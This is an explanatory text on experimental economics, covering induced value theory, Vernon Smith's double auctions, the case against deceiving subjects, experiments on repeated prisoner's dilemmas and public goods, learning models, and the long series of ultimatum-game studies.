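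| Trading day | Units traded (predicted: 6) | Average price (predicted: $2.00) | Spread of prices around $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |

The last column is the standard deviation of prices around the predicted price, as a percentage of that price. This was about 24 cents on the first day and 7 cents on the fifth. Eight of the ten experiments showed a strong tendency towards the predicted price. In one of them, the predicted price was $10.75, far above any seller's cost, and the average price rose from $5.29 on the first day to $10.90 on the fourth. In the essay that Bergstrom quotes, Smith wrote that he was still recovering from the shock. He at first thought the result was an accident and tried again with another class and different supply and demand.

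Because Smith introduced public bidding and repetition together, the comparison with Chamberlin does not by itself show which change mattered. The first trading days help separate the two, since traders had no earlier day to learn from. On those days the volume was above the prediction in four markets, equal to it in three and below it in three, and never off by more than one unit. Public bidding seems to have been enough to prevent the excess trading Chamberlin found. Prices, however, were often far from the prediction on the first day and moved closer to it with repetition.

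Payment cannot explain the difference, because the profits in all ten of Smith's reported experiments were imaginary, like Chamberlin's. But money did help in one market that had failed to reach the predicted price. Every seller in it had a cost of $3.10, so a seller trading at the predicted price of $3.10 would make no profit. Prices settled about 20 cents higher and stayed there even after Smith reduced demand. He later repeated the design with real profits and a payment of 5 cents for each trade. By the second day the market had reached equilibrium, and on the third every trade took place at exactly $3.10. The dominance condition would lead us to expect this, since the original sellers had no reason to bother with a trade that earned them nothing.

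The other failure came from a change in the rules. Smith let only sellers call out prices, expecting this to keep prices high. Some buyers overpaid on the first day, saw others get much better deals, and then refused high offers, so prices stayed below the predicted level. When Smith let buyers bid too, prices moved towards that level.

Competitive equilibrium passed a meaningful test in these markets because it could have failed in many ways. The rules allowed a wide range of prices and volumes, the traders had no information about overall supply and demand, and there were at most a few dozen of them, while textbook theory usually assumes an indefinitely large number. Smith later found convergence with as few as six to eight traders. He also varied the shapes of the supply and demand curves, so the result did not depend on one particular choice. But the results support the theory only for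 double auctions, so they do not contradict Chamberlin's findings about private haggling. They also apply only in steady conditions. In two later experiments with cash rewards, Smith raised demand from one trading day to the next. Traders came to expect rising prices, and by the fifth day of one experiment and the sixth of the other, most trades took place above the equilibrium price.

### What payment does not control

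Ann's utility function dropped out of the derivation because she knew exactly what each purchase would earn her, but it matters when she faces a gamble. A cautious person may take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, while someone indifferent to risk takes the gamble. An experimenter who knows only the dollar payoffs cannot say which choice the theory predicts for a given subject.

Roth and Malouf addressed this by paying subjects in lottery tickets. Suppose each ticket gives a 1% chance of winning $100, and the cautious person must choose between 40 tickets for certain and an even chance of 100 tickets or none. The certain option gives a 40% chance of the prize and the gamble gives a 50% chance, so even this person should now gamble. The remedy assumes that subjects combine the two stages of chance into one overall probability. Someone who sees 40 tickets as a safe gain and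 would hate to end up with none may still take the 40 tickets.

Even when payments are generous, a bad choice may earn only slightly less than a good one. In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Suppose there are two bidders who are indifferent to risk, each with a private value equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. In equilibrium, both bid half their value, so a bidder with a value of $6 bids $3. The other bidder's bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $5, so a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/5 and earns (6 − *b*) × *b*/5 on average. A bid of $3.00 earns $1.80 on average and a bid of $3.60 earns about $1.73, so bidding 20% too much costs the bidder only about 7 cents.

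Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued for this reason that experimenters should judge bidders by the expected earnings they gave up, not by how far their bids were from the prediction. On that measure, he concluded, the evidence against the simple equilibrium models was too weak to reject them. Cox, Smith and Walker, whose research he was criticising, rejected this approach in a comment with the same title and defended their use of bids. Harrison's point is serious for any experiment with a flat payoff curve, but it explains scattered bids better than it explains a consistent bias. In the example above, bidding 60 cents too little costs the same as bidding 60 cents too much, so careless bidders should make both mistakes.

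Payment can also weaken the motives subjects already have, an effect economists call crowding out. In a 2000 study by Gneezy and Rustichini, people who received a small payment for answering IQ questions did worse than people who received nothing, although larger payments worked better. One explanation is that people take a small payment as a sign that the task is unimportant. Very large payments can also backfire, by making people so anxious that they perform worse on tasks requiring memory or creativity.

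The strangest difficulties arise when experimenters pay subjects to report their beliefs honestly. Under a popular method, the binarized scoring rule, a subject states a probability *r* that some event will happen. In its quadratic form, the rule gives the subject a chance of 1 − (1 − *r*)² of winning a prize if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it does not. For a subject who believes the true probability is *p*, the overall chance of winning works out to

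1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*²

The chance of winning is largest when *r* = *p*, so subjects do best by reporting what they believe. Because the reward is a chance at a single prize, their attitudes to risk should not matter. But the incentive is weak near the best answer. Someone who believes the probability is 30% has a 79% chance of winning if they report 30%, and a 75% chance if they report 50%.

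Danz and colleagues tested the binarized scoring rule in 2022 by giving subjects the correct probability and seeing whether they reported it. According to Gneezy's review, when the experimenters explained the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong and only 15% of subjects were consistently truthful. Subjects were most honest when the experimenters withheld the numerical details of the incentives. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. This is awkward for induced value theory, because saliency requires subjects to understand how their choices determine their rewards, yet telling them more about the rewards made their answers worse. A proof that honesty maximises a subject's chance of winning doesn't establish that subjects will believe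 it does.

### Why economists do not deceive subjects

Induced values work only if subjects believe the experimenter. Someone who suspects that the promised payments are a trick, or that the other player does not exist, is no longer playing the game described in the instructions. Siegel warned in the early 1960s that college students were so used to experimental hoaxes that they might not believe they would get their money. Smith took up Siegel's concern and ruled out deception, though he later wrote that his "real reason was that it is immoral". *Experimental Economics*, the field's main journal, does not consider papers that report experiments in which subjects were deceived. Economists usually forbid false statements but let experimenters withhold some information, such as the hypothesis or what subjects in other groups are doing.

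Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested the practical argument in 2008. They deceived some of the participants in one study, told them about it afterwards, and invited participants to another. Significantly fewer of the deceived came back, and many who returned behaved differently in the new games. Deception can therefore spoil someone else's experiment by changing who takes part and what they do. The evidence is weaker for people who have only heard about deception. Ortmann and Hertwig's 2002 review found that being deceived made people suspicious, but found little sign that a bad reputation spread.

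Avoiding deception sometimes takes ingenuity. Eckel and Wilson wanted subjects to play against both real people and simulated ones without knowing which was which. They told the subjects in advance that they would face both, and paid them only for the games against real people.

### Gneezy's case for looser rules

Gneezy thinks economists now apply these rules too rigidly and would loosen four of them: the ban on deception, the use of abstract instructions, induced values, and the requirement to pay subjects. The main argument against the ban is that many experiments have moved online, where participants also take part in psychologists' studies, which often use deception, and may not know or care which rules a particular researcher follows. Economists therefore restrict their own experiments without gaining participants' full trust. Gneezy would keep the strict rule in physical laboratories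 and allow online experimenters to mislead subjects in some cases, but not to lie outright. Tim Cason, a former editor of *Experimental Economics*, half-jokingly gave the best argument for keeping the ban. He said he might publish a paper that used deception, but would then reject every later paper from the same laboratory.

Economists use abstract instructions because words can bring in values that the experimenter did not induce. Smith warned in 1976 against calling the commodity "wheat" to make a market seem realistic. People have cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when experimenters called it the "Community Game" than when they called it the "Wall Street Game". But abstraction can also confuse people. Enke and colleagues gave subjects in Nairobi a logic puzzle about whether a rule had been broken. About 20% solved it when it concerned cards and colours, and about 60% when it concerned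 the drinking age in a bar. Changing the payment from nothing to several months' income made no significant difference. If subjects have misunderstood an abstract game, paying them more may not help, but a few familiar words might. Still, a theory that does not mention wheat or bars makes no prediction about how they affect behaviour, so an experimenter who adds them is also testing the assumption that they have no effect.

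The evidence on payment is mixed too. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies in 1999 and found that payment most commonly had no effect on average performance, although it often made performance less variable. Gneezy argues that hypothetical payoffs may be good enough when a researcher wants to know only the direction of an effect, and that they allow larger samples and stakes too large to pay. In 1980 Smith also thought that asking subjects to act as if their profits were real could be informative, but he warned that the results would vary more with the experimenter, the subjects and the complexity of the task. Researchers who only state payoffs to a language model also rely on it to act as if the payoffs were real.

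Gneezy's argument is strongest for experiments that measure people's own preferences, because induced values may replace the preferences the researcher wants to study, as tokens would have done with the mugs. It is weaker for tests of a theory, because the payoffs are part of the game and without them a surprising result has too many possible explanations. The economist Jim Cox replied that a model that fails in the laboratory with induced values has failed, whatever happens elsewhere. Gneezy also credits the strict rules with some of the field's reliability. In one set of studies, 61% of economics experiments replicated, compared with 36% in psychology, though the two fields differ in more than their rules. Gneezy would keep payment as standard and relax it mainly for secondary measurements, such as a few unpaid questions about risk alongside a paid game.

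## Repeating the game without turning it into another game

Smith's traders often needed several trading days to reach the predicted price, so an experiment that ended after the first day would have counted against a theory that did well by the fifth. Tests of game theory should also allow time for learning, because people meeting a game for the first time may misread the payoffs or not know what others tend to do. Playing again gives them experience, but if the same two people keep playing each other, they are playing one long game, as Nash objected to Flood and Dresher. Experimenters therefore need to give subjects experience without letting them form a relationship with a particular opponent.

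### Changing partners

The usual solution, a new partner for each game, comes in several forms. In random rematching, a computer draws new pairs from everyone in the session and tells nobody whom they are facing. Two subjects may meet again, but neither will know it, so they can't retaliate for what the other did in an earlier game. Perfect-stranger matching never pairs the same two people twice.

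Even strangers can affect each other indirectly. Ann might defect against Ben, who then defects against Carla, who later defects against Ann. Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that the threat of such a chain can sustain cooperation in a small enough group. Each player cooperates until they meet a defector, then always defects, so a single defection spreads through the group and eventually hurts the person who started it. The "turnpike" design, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the same year, rules this out by ordering the meetings so that if Ann has met Ben and Ben then meets Carla, Ann never meets Carla afterwards.

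These precautions limit how much experience subjects can gain. In a session of 20 people, nobody can have more than 19 different partners, and the turnpike allows fewer still, while random rematching has no such limit. The precautions also seem to matter little. In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) reanalysed the raw data from many experiments and found no difference in first-round cooperation between the three procedures. They also describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which groups of 6 and 14 could have sustained cooperation by Kandori's method, but cooperation fell to about the level expected in single games. Groups of four did keep cooperating in an experiment by Camera and Casari, though the payoffs favoured cooperation even in a single game. Random rematching is probably safe unless the group is very small.

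### Ending the game at random

Changing partners is the right approach for predictions about a single play. But much of game theory concerns people who keep meeting and don't know which meeting will be the last. Theorists model this as a game that goes on forever, with later payoffs counting for less. No laboratory can run an endless game, so in 1978 Roth and Murnighan introduced a substitute in which each round is followed by another with a fixed probability δ (delta), which the subjects know. If δ is ¾, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 4 rounds on average. For someone indifferent to risk, a dollar in the next round is then worth 75 cents now, because there is a 75% chance of getting to earn it, and the game is equivalent to the theorists' infinite one.

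The substitute works if subjects understand and believe it. When Dal Bó asked subjects how long such games would last, their average guesses were 1.96 rounds for δ = ½ and 3.81 for δ = ¾, close to the true averages of 2 and 4. Reinhard Selten and colleagues objected that subjects know an experiment cannot go on forever, so they may still expect a last round. If so, they should behave as they do in games of known length. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó ran both kinds of game with the same average length and found more cooperation when the end was random.

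The random length of games also adds some noise. According to the survey, a subject whose previous game lasted 15 rounds is about six percentage points more likely to start the next one by cooperating than a subject whose previous game lasted five. Long games are also rare. When δ is ¾, only about 6% run past ten rounds. One way to observe more of them is to have subjects play in blocks of fixed length and tell them only at the end of each block whether the game ended during it. Subjects earn nothing for rounds played after the game ended. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared this method with others. Under all of them, subjects cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but the size of the difference depended on the method.

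### Two thresholds for cooperation

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are ordered *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the temptation payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *R* is the reward from mutual cooperation, *P* is the punishment from mutual defection, and *S* is the "sucker's" payoff from cooperating with a defector.

Suppose your partner plays the "grim" strategy, cooperating until you defect and then defecting for good. If you always cooperate, you can expect to earn

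*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ)

If you defect now, you get *T* once and *P* in every later round:

*T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

Two grim players are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium above this threshold. Below it, the game isn't expected to last long enough for the threat of punishment to outweigh the immediate gain. For the Flood–Dresher payoffs, the formula gives ½ for Row and ⅔ for Column, which is why that game needed at least a two-thirds chance of continuing.

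*S* does not appear in the formula, because in this equilibrium nobody ever cooperates with a defector. A real player can't be so sure. John Harsanyi and Selten proposed a way to take account of this doubt, called risk dominance. Imagine that your partner is equally likely to play grim or to defect always, and ask which of those two strategies would earn you more. Grim earns *R*/(1 − δ) against a grim partner and *S* + δ*P*/(1 − δ) against a defector. Always defecting earns *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ) against a grim partner and *P*/(1 − δ) against a defector. Averaging each pair and comparing the results, grim does at least as well when

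δ ≥ (*T* − *R* + *P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*)

This second threshold is always higher than the first. Above it, cooperation is also the safer choice, meaning it has the higher expected payoff even if you think your partner is as likely to defect as to cooperate.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) chose payoffs on both sides of the thresholds. They set *T* = 50, *P* = 25 and *S* = 12 points, and varied *R* across three values.

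| Reward *R* | Cooperation can be an equilibrium above | Cooperation is the safer choice above |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18/25 = 0.72 | 31/38 = 0.82 |
| 40 | 10/25 = 0.40 | 23/38 = 0.61 |
| 48 | 2/25 = 0.08 | 15/38 = 0.39 |

### What experienced players did

They combined each reward with a continuation probability of ½ or ¾, making six treatments. The subjects were 266 students at New York University, and each faced only one treatment. Subjects kept the same partner for a whole repeated game and then changed partners at random. Each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, enough to gain experience of the repeated game itself. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round of a repeated game, so that games of different lengths can be compared fairly.

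| δ | *R* | Can be an equilibrium | Safer choice | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 32 | No | No | 34% | 10% |
| ½ | 40 | Yes | No | 54% | 19% |
| ½ | 48 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 39% |
| ¾ | 32 | Yes | No | 34% | 26% |
| ¾ | 40 | Yes | Yes | 37% | 61% |
| ¾ | 48 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 85% |

Results from the first game give little support to the theory. With *R* at 40, subjects even cooperated less when the game was likely to last longer. The predicted differences appeared as subjects gained experience. Cooperation fell from 29% in the earliest games to under 6% after 110 rounds of play where it could not be an equilibrium, and rose from 47% to 71% where it was the safer choice.

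Their subjects' inexperience had misled earlier researchers. Roth and Murnighan's subjects played only one repeated game per treatment, and raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased cooperation only from 19% to 36%. Roth later called the evidence on repetition equivocal. Using data from later experiments, the survey estimates that by the fifteenth game with the same payoffs, the same increase in δ would have raised cooperation from 20% to 81%.

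The survey pools data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. In the seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects began by cooperating when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. If the games are split at the second threshold instead, the shares are 56% and 16%. Papers co-written by Dal Bó or Fréchette supplied 73% of the subjects, but the two report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

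These tests supported repeated-game theory's prediction that experienced players mostly stop cooperating unless the future matters enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. The theory is much worse at predicting when they will cooperate, because always defecting is an equilibrium too. By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than they could guarantee themselves. In the treatment with δ = ¾ and *R* = 32, subjects defected in the first round about three-quarters of the time, which contradicts economists' common assumption that players would settle on an equilibrium that was good for everyone.

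Risk dominance helps predict whether subjects will cooperate, but it isn't enough on its own. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was the safer choice, subjects cooperated less in the last game than in the first. The survey includes two treatments with the same δ of 0.875, both above the second threshold. In one, 86% of subjects began their seventh game by cooperating. In the other, where subjects lost far more by cooperating when the other player defected, only about a third did.

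A finer measure is how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate for cooperating to be the better choice. With δ = ¾ and *R* = 48, playing grim has a higher expected payoff than always defecting if there is more than a 16% chance that the partner is also playing grim. With *R* = 32, the chance must be more than 81%. Game theorists call this figure the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. Cooperation is generally higher where the figure is lower, especially once it is below one half. This rule is useful for predicting behaviour, but it is based on only two strategies, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't require people to follow it.

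The strategies people used also fit the theory only partly. Subjects punished defection, as the theory requires, but many seem to have played tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last choice. After a single lapse, two such players would take turns defecting, and if the game was likely enough to continue, either could do better by forgiving the lapse. Tit-for-tat is therefore not a subgame-perfect equilibrium strategy in general, though it works well enough between people who never lapse.

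### When everyone knows the last round

If subjects know which round is last, the backward argument that Nash applied to the Flood–Dresher game rules out cooperation from the start. Experiments had produced conflicting evidence about whether people learn this. Selten and Stoecker found that defection began earlier as subjects gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found that it began later. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and reported a new one to find out why the results differed.

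Their subjects played up to 30 repeated games, changing partners between games. Each game lasted either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, defecting against a cooperator paid 63 and left the cooperator with 22. In the "difficult" version, those payoffs were 87 and 5.

A longer game makes cooperation more valuable, but it is also harder to reason backwards through, which many researchers had supposed was why people cooperate more in longer games. To separate the two explanations, Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs for which cooperating in the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game requires the same confidence in one's partner. In the easy four-round game, grim earns 204 points against grim and 139 against a constant defector, while always defecting earns 180 and 156. Choosing grim over always defecting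 therefore gains 24 points against a grim partner and loses 17 against a constant defector, so grim is the better choice when the chance of a grim partner is above 17/41, or about 41%. In the difficult eight-round game, the gain is 48 and the loss is 34, which gives the same threshold.

| Game | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
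| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% |

The two middle rows do not differ significantly, although one game requires twice as many steps of backward reasoning as the other. A game's length seems to affect first-round cooperation mainly by changing what cooperation is worth.

In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation rose as subjects played more games, while last-round cooperation fell from 9% to 3%. Among pairs who got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Many subjects switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting at first, but later most cooperated up to some planned round and then defected for good. This change reduced early defections, even though the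 planned round came earlier and earlier. Researchers who stopped after a few games could therefore conclude that people learn to cooperate, while a longer experiment found the slow unravelling that the backward argument predicts.

### Giving that declines and restarts

In a public-goods game, several people decide how much to contribute to something that benefits them all. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, put subjects in groups of five and gave each person 50 tokens per round. Subjects earned one cent for each token they kept, and every group member, including the contributor, earned half a cent for each token contributed. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 2.5 cents but cost its contributor a net half cent. A selfish player contributes nothing, although everyone earns $1.25 if all contribute everything and only 50 cents if nobody contributes anything.

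In experiments like this, people typically start by contributing about half their tokens and contribute less as the rounds go on. One explanation is that they gradually learn that keeping the tokens pays more. Another is that they already understood this but contributed early to encourage others, and stopped as the end approached. Andreoni tried to separate learning from strategy by running two versions of the ten-round game. "Partners" stayed in one group, while a computer reshuffled "Strangers" after every round. Strangers could learn just as much, but they had little to gain from encouraging people they might not meet again. If strategy explained the early contributions, Partners should have contributed more than Strangers.

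They contributed less. Partners gave 16.6 tokens on average and Strangers 20.7, and in the last round 70% of Partners gave nothing, compared with 43% of Strangers. Andreoni then surprised some of the subjects by announcing another ten rounds. People who had learned that contributing doesn't pay should have gone on keeping their tokens. Strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 but were down to 5.3 two rounds later. Partners went back almost exactly to what they had given in the very first round, and did not drop off as quickly. (Andreoni's budget ran out, so he stopped after three of the promised ten rounds, a deception that he advised others to avoid.)

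The restart is good evidence that learning the incentives does not fully explain the decline. The comparison between Partners and Strangers is less reliable. *Partners and strangers revisited* (Croson, 1996) repeated the experiment with groups of four and found that Partners gave more, as the strategic explanation predicts, though the restart again affected Partners more than Strangers. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) counted 13 such comparisons. Strangers gave more in four, Partners gave more in five, and four found no difference. One of those experiments, by Palfrey and Prisbrey, suggests that changing partners mostly makes people's choices more erratic, which could push the average either way.

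People may also contribute because they like to cooperate, and stop when others don't. In 1995 Andreoni tested for this by paying some subjects based on how their earnings ranked against those of others. Contributing could then only lower a subject's rank, so those who still contributed were presumably confused. He attributed at least a third of contributions in the ordinary game to confusion and at least 43% to a taste for cooperation. Many subjects seem to have understood the incentives well before they acted on them, because they first tried to get others to cooperate and gave up when that didn't work.

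### Models of learning

The definition of equilibrium leaves open how players would reach one, so economists also needed theories of learning. McKinney and Roth note that experimental results helped to interest economists in such theories. Ido Erev and Roth published one of the best known in 1998. In its simplest form, a player has a propensity for each action, chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their propensities, and adds whatever an action earns to its propensity. Suppose actions A and B both start at 10, so each is equally likely. If the player picks A and earns 5, A's propensity rises to 15 and its probability to 15/25, or 60%. The player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent, or even that there is one. Erev and Roth tested such models on games that people had played at least 100 times and whose only equilibrium was in mixed strategies. Even a version with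 a single adjustable parameter predicted people's choices better than equilibrium did.

Other models assume that people learn about their partners. In one by Embrey and colleagues, each simulated player keeps a weight for each strategy a partner might be using. After each game, the player shrinks the old weights by some fraction and adds one to the weight of the strategy that best matches what the partner did. The player then picks the strategy that would earn the most against that mixture, with some random error. Embrey and colleagues fitted the model to each subject separately and used it to simulate up to 1,000 games, far more than anyone could play in a laboratory. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could remain above 80% even after long experience. In the other three games, it soon fell below 10%.

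Such a model also lets researchers change the game while keeping the learners the same. When Embrey and colleagues put the simulated subjects from the easy eight-round game into the difficult one, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Cooperation had lasted in the easy treatment because its payoffs meant that people lost little by cooperating slightly too long, not because those people were unusually slow to learn.

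A learning model's good fit to the data does not prove that people were learning, since a strategic player's choices can also change over time. A better test keeps subjects' experience the same and varies only whether more rounds will follow. Reuben and Suetens did this in 2012 by letting subjects make two choices for the same round, one in case it was the last and one in case it was not. The subjects had learned the same amount in both cases, but they cooperated more when the game might continue. Few cooperated in a final round, even when they knew that their partner had. To detect learning, researchers can look for effects of past experience that no longer matters strategically. In the survey's data, subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to begin by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, although their new partner was usually someone else. They had probably become more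 optimistic about the other people in the room, though a good experience may just have left them in a more generous mood.

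## Deciding what a failed prediction refutes

Subjects may do something the theory rules out even when the experimenter has chosen a good game, paid them and given them plenty of practice. The theory may be wrong. But every experiment also relies on assumptions outside the theory, called auxiliary assumptions, such as that the subjects understood the instructions and cared about the money. If one of those was false, the theory may still be right.

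Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, argues that every experiment has this problem. The prediction follows only from the theory and the auxiliary assumptions together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is false, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

### Excuses that never run out

Smith's example from physics is Walter Kaufmann's 1905 experiment, in which measurements of fast electrons contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein granted that the deviations were systematic and well beyond Kaufmann's margin of error, and that Max Planck had confirmed the calculations. But he said that only more varied observations could show whether the theory was wrong or the experiment had an unrecognised error. Alfred Bucherer then found a problem with Kaufmann's experiments and got results that supported Einstein. Einstein was right to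 wait, but he could have given the same answer if Bucherer had agreed with Kaufmann, and again after the next experiment.

In economics, the usual excuse for a failed prediction is that the payoffs were too small. Suppose subjects don't choose the equilibrium, a theorist blames the stakes, and the experimenter multiplies them by ten. If the prediction fails again, the theorist can ask for a hundred times as much, and no result will ever count against the theory. If it succeeds at some level of pay, the experimenter has found that level by trial, because the theory didn't specify it. Smith's conclusion that the theory has no predictive content in this second case is too strong, because a theory that works whenever a day's wages are at stake still makes predictions, though fewer than its supporters thought. He is more convincing when he calls it "something of a minor scandal" that economists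 whose models predict the same choice at any payoff complain about low payoffs instead of modelling their effect.

Another common excuse for a failed prediction is that student subjects are too unsophisticated. McCabe and Smith tested this with a game in which a player can risk trusting a partner or take a safe equilibrium payoff. Undergraduates and graduate students behaved alike. Economics professors took the equilibrium payoff more often than the students did and earned less.

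Changing an experiment to satisfy one assumption can interfere with another. Giving subjects more practice with new partners requires larger groups, but Burnham, McCabe and Smith found that pairs trusted each other less in sessions of 24 people than in sessions of 12. A design meant to allow learning may therefore also reduce trust.

Smith doesn't think any of this should worry experimenters much. When they disagree about why a prediction failed, they usually run another experiment that changes the suspected cause. They have done this more thoroughly for the ultimatum game than for almost any other game.

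### An offer that should be accepted

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing.

Say the sum is $10, offers are in whole cents, and both players want only money. A responder offered one cent accepts because the alternative is nothing, and she would accept any larger offer too. The proposer can work this out, so he offers one cent, or nothing if he expects her to accept that as well. These are the only subgame-perfect outcomes. Many other divisions are Nash equilibria, but only because the responder threatens to reject anything less, which would cost her money to carry out.

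*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment on this game. Werner Güth had a grant of 1,000 German marks and wanted to know whether the fairness psychologists had seen when people divided rewards would persist in the simplest possible strategic game. According to Falk's lecture notes *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 21 pairs bargained over sums of 4 to 10 marks. The average offer was 37%, and seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half.

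Later experiments found even higher offers, usually averaging 40% to 50% of the money, according to Güth and Kocher's *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (2013). Responders almost always accept such offers and reject most offers below 20%.

The rejections are stronger evidence against the theory than the generous offers are. A proposer who cares only about money should still make a high offer if he expects responders to reject low ones, and responders reject them often enough that offers of 40% to 50% earn proposers the most. So the proposers may have been selfish and well informed. The same explanation doesn't work for a responder who turns down $2, because she is choosing between $2 and nothing, without having to predict anyone's behaviour or reason backwards from a later stage.

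### Six attempts to explain the failure

The first possible explanation was inexperience. When Güth and his colleagues had their subjects play again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, slightly closer to the prediction, and only two offers were equal splits. But responders rejected five of the 21 offers, so low offers were still risky even after the proposers had gained experience.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985), in *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory*, thought the one-round game might be a special case. In their experiment, the first player proposed a division of 100 pence. A second player who rejected it then proposed a division of 25 pence, and if the first player rejected that, both got nothing. In the last round the second player can claim almost all of the 25 pence, so the first player should offer about 25 pence at the start. Most subjects began by offering about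 half. Binmore and colleagues then gave the first move to people who had just played second, and the most common offer dropped to about 25 pence. They concluded that, except in the one-round game, backward reasoning by self-interested players predicts bargaining reasonably well once people have a little experience.

However, their instructions had told subjects that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by trying to maximise their winnings. The experiment may therefore have shown that people can play selfishly when asked to, not that they want to. Smith argues more generally that instructions affect two-person games so much that experimenters should treat them as one of the conditions being tested.

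Longer bargaining games provided a better test. In theory, the first player in a two-round game should offer the whole sum available in round two. In a three-round game, she should offer less, because the second player would have to leave her the round-three sum to get an agreement in round two. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel varied the number of rounds in 1988 and found that the most common opening offer was the round-two sum in games of every length, so the two-round results alone would have seemed to support the theory.

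Ochs and Roth (1989) varied both the number of rounds and how fast the money shrank, and had subjects play ten games with changing opponents. Responders rejected about 16% of opening offers. In roughly four-fifths of these cases, they then proposed a division that gave them less money than they had just turned down. For example, someone might refuse $3 out of $10 and then suggest splitting the remaining $5 equally. A person who wanted only money would have no reason to do this, whatever they believed about the other player, because the new proposal can bring them at most $2.50. Ochs and Roth found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from earlier experiments. They suggested that subjects cared about something besides money, and that this might explain why the earlier researchers had reached conflicting conclusions.

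Nobody yet knew whether proposers made high offers out of fairness or out of fear of rejection. Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton separated the two motives in 1994 with the dictator game, in which the second player cannot reject the offer. Dictators would give nothing if fear were the whole explanation, and as much as proposers offer in the ultimatum game if fairness were. With $10 to divide, dictators gave less than a quarter on average and about a fifth gave nothing, while ultimatum proposers offered close to half. Both motives seem to matter, and fear of rejection accounts for much of the offer.

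Dictators may also give because the experimenter is watching. Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith tested this in the same year with a double-blind procedure that kept both the experimenter and the other subjects from finding out who had given what. Each dictator took an envelope of dollar bills and blank slips of paper to a private place, removed some of the contents and sealed it. A few envelopes held only blank slips, so an envelope returned without money did not prove that anyone had been selfish. Nearly two-thirds of the dictators gave nothing. Riedl's survey *Experimental Economics* (2011) reports that average giving ranges from 10% to 52% across dictator experiments, depending mainly on how anonymous the dictators are.

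This result weakens the evidence that people are generous much more than it weakens the evidence that responders aren't purely selfish. It shows that many people give less when nobody can identify them. But a recipient in the dictator game has no decision to make, so the experiment provides little evidence about why responders in the ultimatum game refuse money.

The way players get their roles also affects the offers. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did. Proposers then offered about a third of the money, so the split matched the 2:1 ratio of the prices. Hoffman and colleagues let subjects earn the proposer's role in a contest, and that also changed the results. Equal splits are evidently common partly because neither player has done anything to deserve the money. The auction changed the division that players considered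 fair rather than making them selfish.

The stakes still had to be tested. Lisa Cameron had subjects in Indonesia divide 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income, and the usual pattern continued. But proposers rarely risk a low offer when so much is at stake, so researchers see too few low offers to learn how often people would reject them. Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy, Hoffman and List solved this in 2011 by running the game in poor villages in north-east India with instructions that encouraged proposers to offer little. The sums ranged from 20 rupees to 20,000, or from under two hours' wages to well over half a year's. Rejections of low offers became rarer as the sums grew, and almost disappeared at the largest.

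So the theorists who blamed the stakes were shown to be partly right about 30 years after the first experiment. The prediction that responders act selfishly nearly holds when even a low offer equals weeks of a poor person's pay. It fails at the stakes found in most experiments and in many ordinary disputes.

### Changing what the players want

The prediction rested on two claims. The first is that players reason backwards and choose what is best for them, and the second is that more money is best for them. Rejections and disadvantageous counteroffers directly contradict the second claim, whether or not the first is true. Experimenters who work with induced values would say that the reward was no longer dominant.

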